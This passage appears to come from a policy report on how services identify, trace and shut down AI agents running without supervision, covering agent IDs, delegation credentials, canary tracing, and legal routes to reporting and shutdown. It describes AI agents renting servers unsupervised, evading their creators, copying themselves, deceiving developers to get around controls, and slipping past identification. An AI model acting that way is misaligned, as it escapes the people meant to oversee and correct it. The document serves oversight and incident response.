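One proposal is to give each agent an ID that it shows to the services it uses. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID with two parts. The identifier is a unique string for one instance, which is roughly a single chat session or running agent. The attributes are other information a service might want, such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, the company running it, and any agents that it started or that started it.

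To rely on an ID, a service has to know that:

- nobody altered it on the way
- the organisation named as its issuer really issued it
- it belongs to the agent presenting it

Digital signatures and other existing methods can handle most of this. The service also has to trust the issuer, which is not a technical problem.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and disrupts several websites at once. Each site can block the agent, but it can still move on to new sites. If the sites have its ID, they can all report it to the company running the agent, which sees several complaints about the same instance and shuts it down. The same approach could help with computing purchases. If ten sellers each rented one server to the same agent, each would normally see one unremarkable customer. With a shared ID, the sellers could discover that one agent had rented all ten servers, provided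 that they compared records.

An agent's ID doesn't necessarily name a person. Linking the agent to a human or company that can answer for it is a separate step, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call "identity binding". The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when legally justified, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose certificates for claims about an agent, including how much autonomy its operator has authorised. A certificate that somebody regularly reviews the agent's actions would come close to providing the information missing from sellers' records, but it would be only as reliable as the organisation issuing it. They cite a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. According to one study, sites with its seal were less trustworthy than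 sites without it.

The companies that run AI systems for customers would issue most IDs. Services could encourage their use by giving faster access to agents that have them, and governments could require them for large financial transactions. But people who run their own models, including on rented cloud machines, have no company to issue them an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service for them, similar to the free service that issues security certificates to websites, and leaves the details to later work.

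### Proving who authorised an agent

An ID describes the agent, while a delegation credential shows what somebody has allowed it to do. South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify three things:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent
- that the agent is acting for a particular person
- that this person has given it permission for the action it is attempting

The user signs a digital authorisation that names the agent and lists its permissions and any limits. A cryptographic link ties the authorisation to the user's own digital identity, which could be verified or just an email account. A seller can learn much less from the authorisation if the identity is only an email account.

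South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Both need changes to work well for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent, and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. But an agent may work for days after its user has gone and hand parts of the job to other agents. If developers don't adapt the standard, agents end up either reusing their user's login, so the service can't tell the two apart, or carrying a key with far more access than they need.

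*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for delegation chains. Each agent can pass on only permissions that it already has, the service checks every link back to the person at the start, and that person can cancel the authority. For example, if a company authorised an agent to rent one server, the agent could let a helper rent one but not two. The proposal also recommends time limits. There is still no standard format for these chains, which *AI Identity* describes as a gap that holds back adoption by companies.

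Time limits could be especially useful for finding abandoned agents. A credential shows that somebody authorised an agent, but not that anyone is still supervising it. If the credential expired after 30 days and a person had to approve each renewal, a seller would at least know that someone had approved the agent within the past month.

### Credentials from payment and web companies

Companies have meanwhile introduced credentials for narrower purposes, mainly so that websites and shops can accept agents without opening the door to every bot.

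| Credential | Introduced by | What it proves | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (2025) | Cloudflare and others | Which company's bot or agent sent a request | Companies that run agents, and websites |
| Agent Pay (2025) | Mastercard | That a registered agent may pay with a customer's card | Card issuers, agent companies and shops |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (2025) | Visa, with Cloudflare | That Visa has approved the agent and it has come to shop | Agent companies and shops |
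| Agent Payments Protocol (2025) | Google | That a user signed an instruction to buy something, within stated limits | Agent companies, shops and payment companies |

Web Bot Auth is the simplest way to identify an agent's requests. The agent's company publishes a cryptographic key and keeps a matching key secret. It signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's agent but doesn't identify the customer using the agent.

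The payment credentials provide more information about the customer, because a bank or card company has already identified the person behind the card. Under the arrangement Cloudflare and Stripe announced in April 2026, Stripe similarly vouches for a signed-in user. All of these give a seller better evidence of who the legal buyer is and what they agreed to. They don't show that the buyer is watching, and a seller that accepts ordinary cards or cryptocurrency will still have customers who use none of them.

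### Agents without a credential

An agent without a credential doesn't stand out, because people and ordinary software don't have one either. It may pass for a person on a website, or for an ordinary program at a cloud provider. A website could turn away agents without credentials only if it could recognise them as agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues consider looking for visitors that act faster than a human could, and they describe CAPTCHAs as unreliable.

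Sellers could close the gap by requiring every customer, human or AI, to prove what they are. That would be a heavy demand, because people have good reasons to use the internet without identifying themselves, and an ID that an agent uses across sites could reveal a lot about its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit AI systems without IDs but might restrict how fast they could act. A rule confined to large GPU rentals would affect far fewer people, but it would miss an agent renting a single server.

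*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent through the company that serves its model, which doesn't require the agent to carry anything. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text (a canary) where the agent will read it. The text then passes through the model, and the company searches its records for it to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid them. A second kind, which relies on meaning instead of exact words, still worked when someone tried to interfere. The search needs a company with records, so it can't trace an agent running an open-weight model on its own rented server.

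### After somebody finds the agent

Suppose a cloud provider becomes convinced that nobody is directing the agent on one of its machines. It can normally suspend the account if the customer has lied, failed to pay or created a security risk. If the bills are up to date and the work is harmless, the provider may have no obvious reason to suspend the account, and it might call the account holder first. A payment company can also block the agent's card or wallet, and the developer of a closed model can cut off the agent's access to it.

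Suspending an agent's account stops its work on that account's machines but may not reveal where else it is running. The provider would ideally save its logs and payment records before deleting anything. OpenAI lost useful evidence when it rebuilt its package server without doing so.

#### Telling other sellers and the government

Cloud providers have no general system for warning each other about unsupervised agents. American banks have legal protection when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other, but Congress has created nothing similar for cloud providers. US law is fairly permissive about a provider sharing customers' records, though not their content, with another company. The general ban on giving those records to the government has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but an agent quietly running on a paid-for server would rarely qualify.

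State laws have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's SB 53 among several recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control over AI. SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

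These duties would cover few of the purchases considered here. In California, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that rents a server and does freelance work on it may not meet either condition. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, not on the cloud provider that found the agent, and the developer can't see an open-weight model running elsewhere. The provider could still report voluntarily, since SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents.

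#### Ordering a shutdown

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined how governments would handle a more serious case, the loss of control of an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no common way to recognise a loss of control and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger. They recommended, among other things, that governments share more information, including by tracking compute, and that developers write escalation plans and practise using them.

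Others have found the same lack of preparation. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing such a system and limiting the damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. RAND has, however, run four exercises in which participants played the senior officials who would advise the US president during an AI crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

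A court can order a provider in its own country to turn off a machine, and police with a warrant can seize it, but neither has that power abroad. Many countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which provides round-the-clock contacts and a quick way to ask another member to preserve computer data. But the convention deals with criminal investigations, so the authorities would have to point to a crime. Lying about the customer's identity might qualify, but there might be no crime if an agent exceeded its authority while its owner was real and its bills were paid.

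China is not a member of the convention, though its government has considered the danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese framework for AI safety acknowledges that an AI could evade its creators and acquire resources to copy itself. The paper adds that China's existing emergency system could provide a basis for responding. An American request to switch off a server in China would still depend on Chinese officials agreeing that there was an emergency.

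If copies of an open-weight agent were running in several countries, each government would have to find and approach the providers in its own country, because no developer could stop all the copies at once. Chan, Wei and colleagues say it is an open question which organisations should respond to incidents involving agents that people run on their own hardware.
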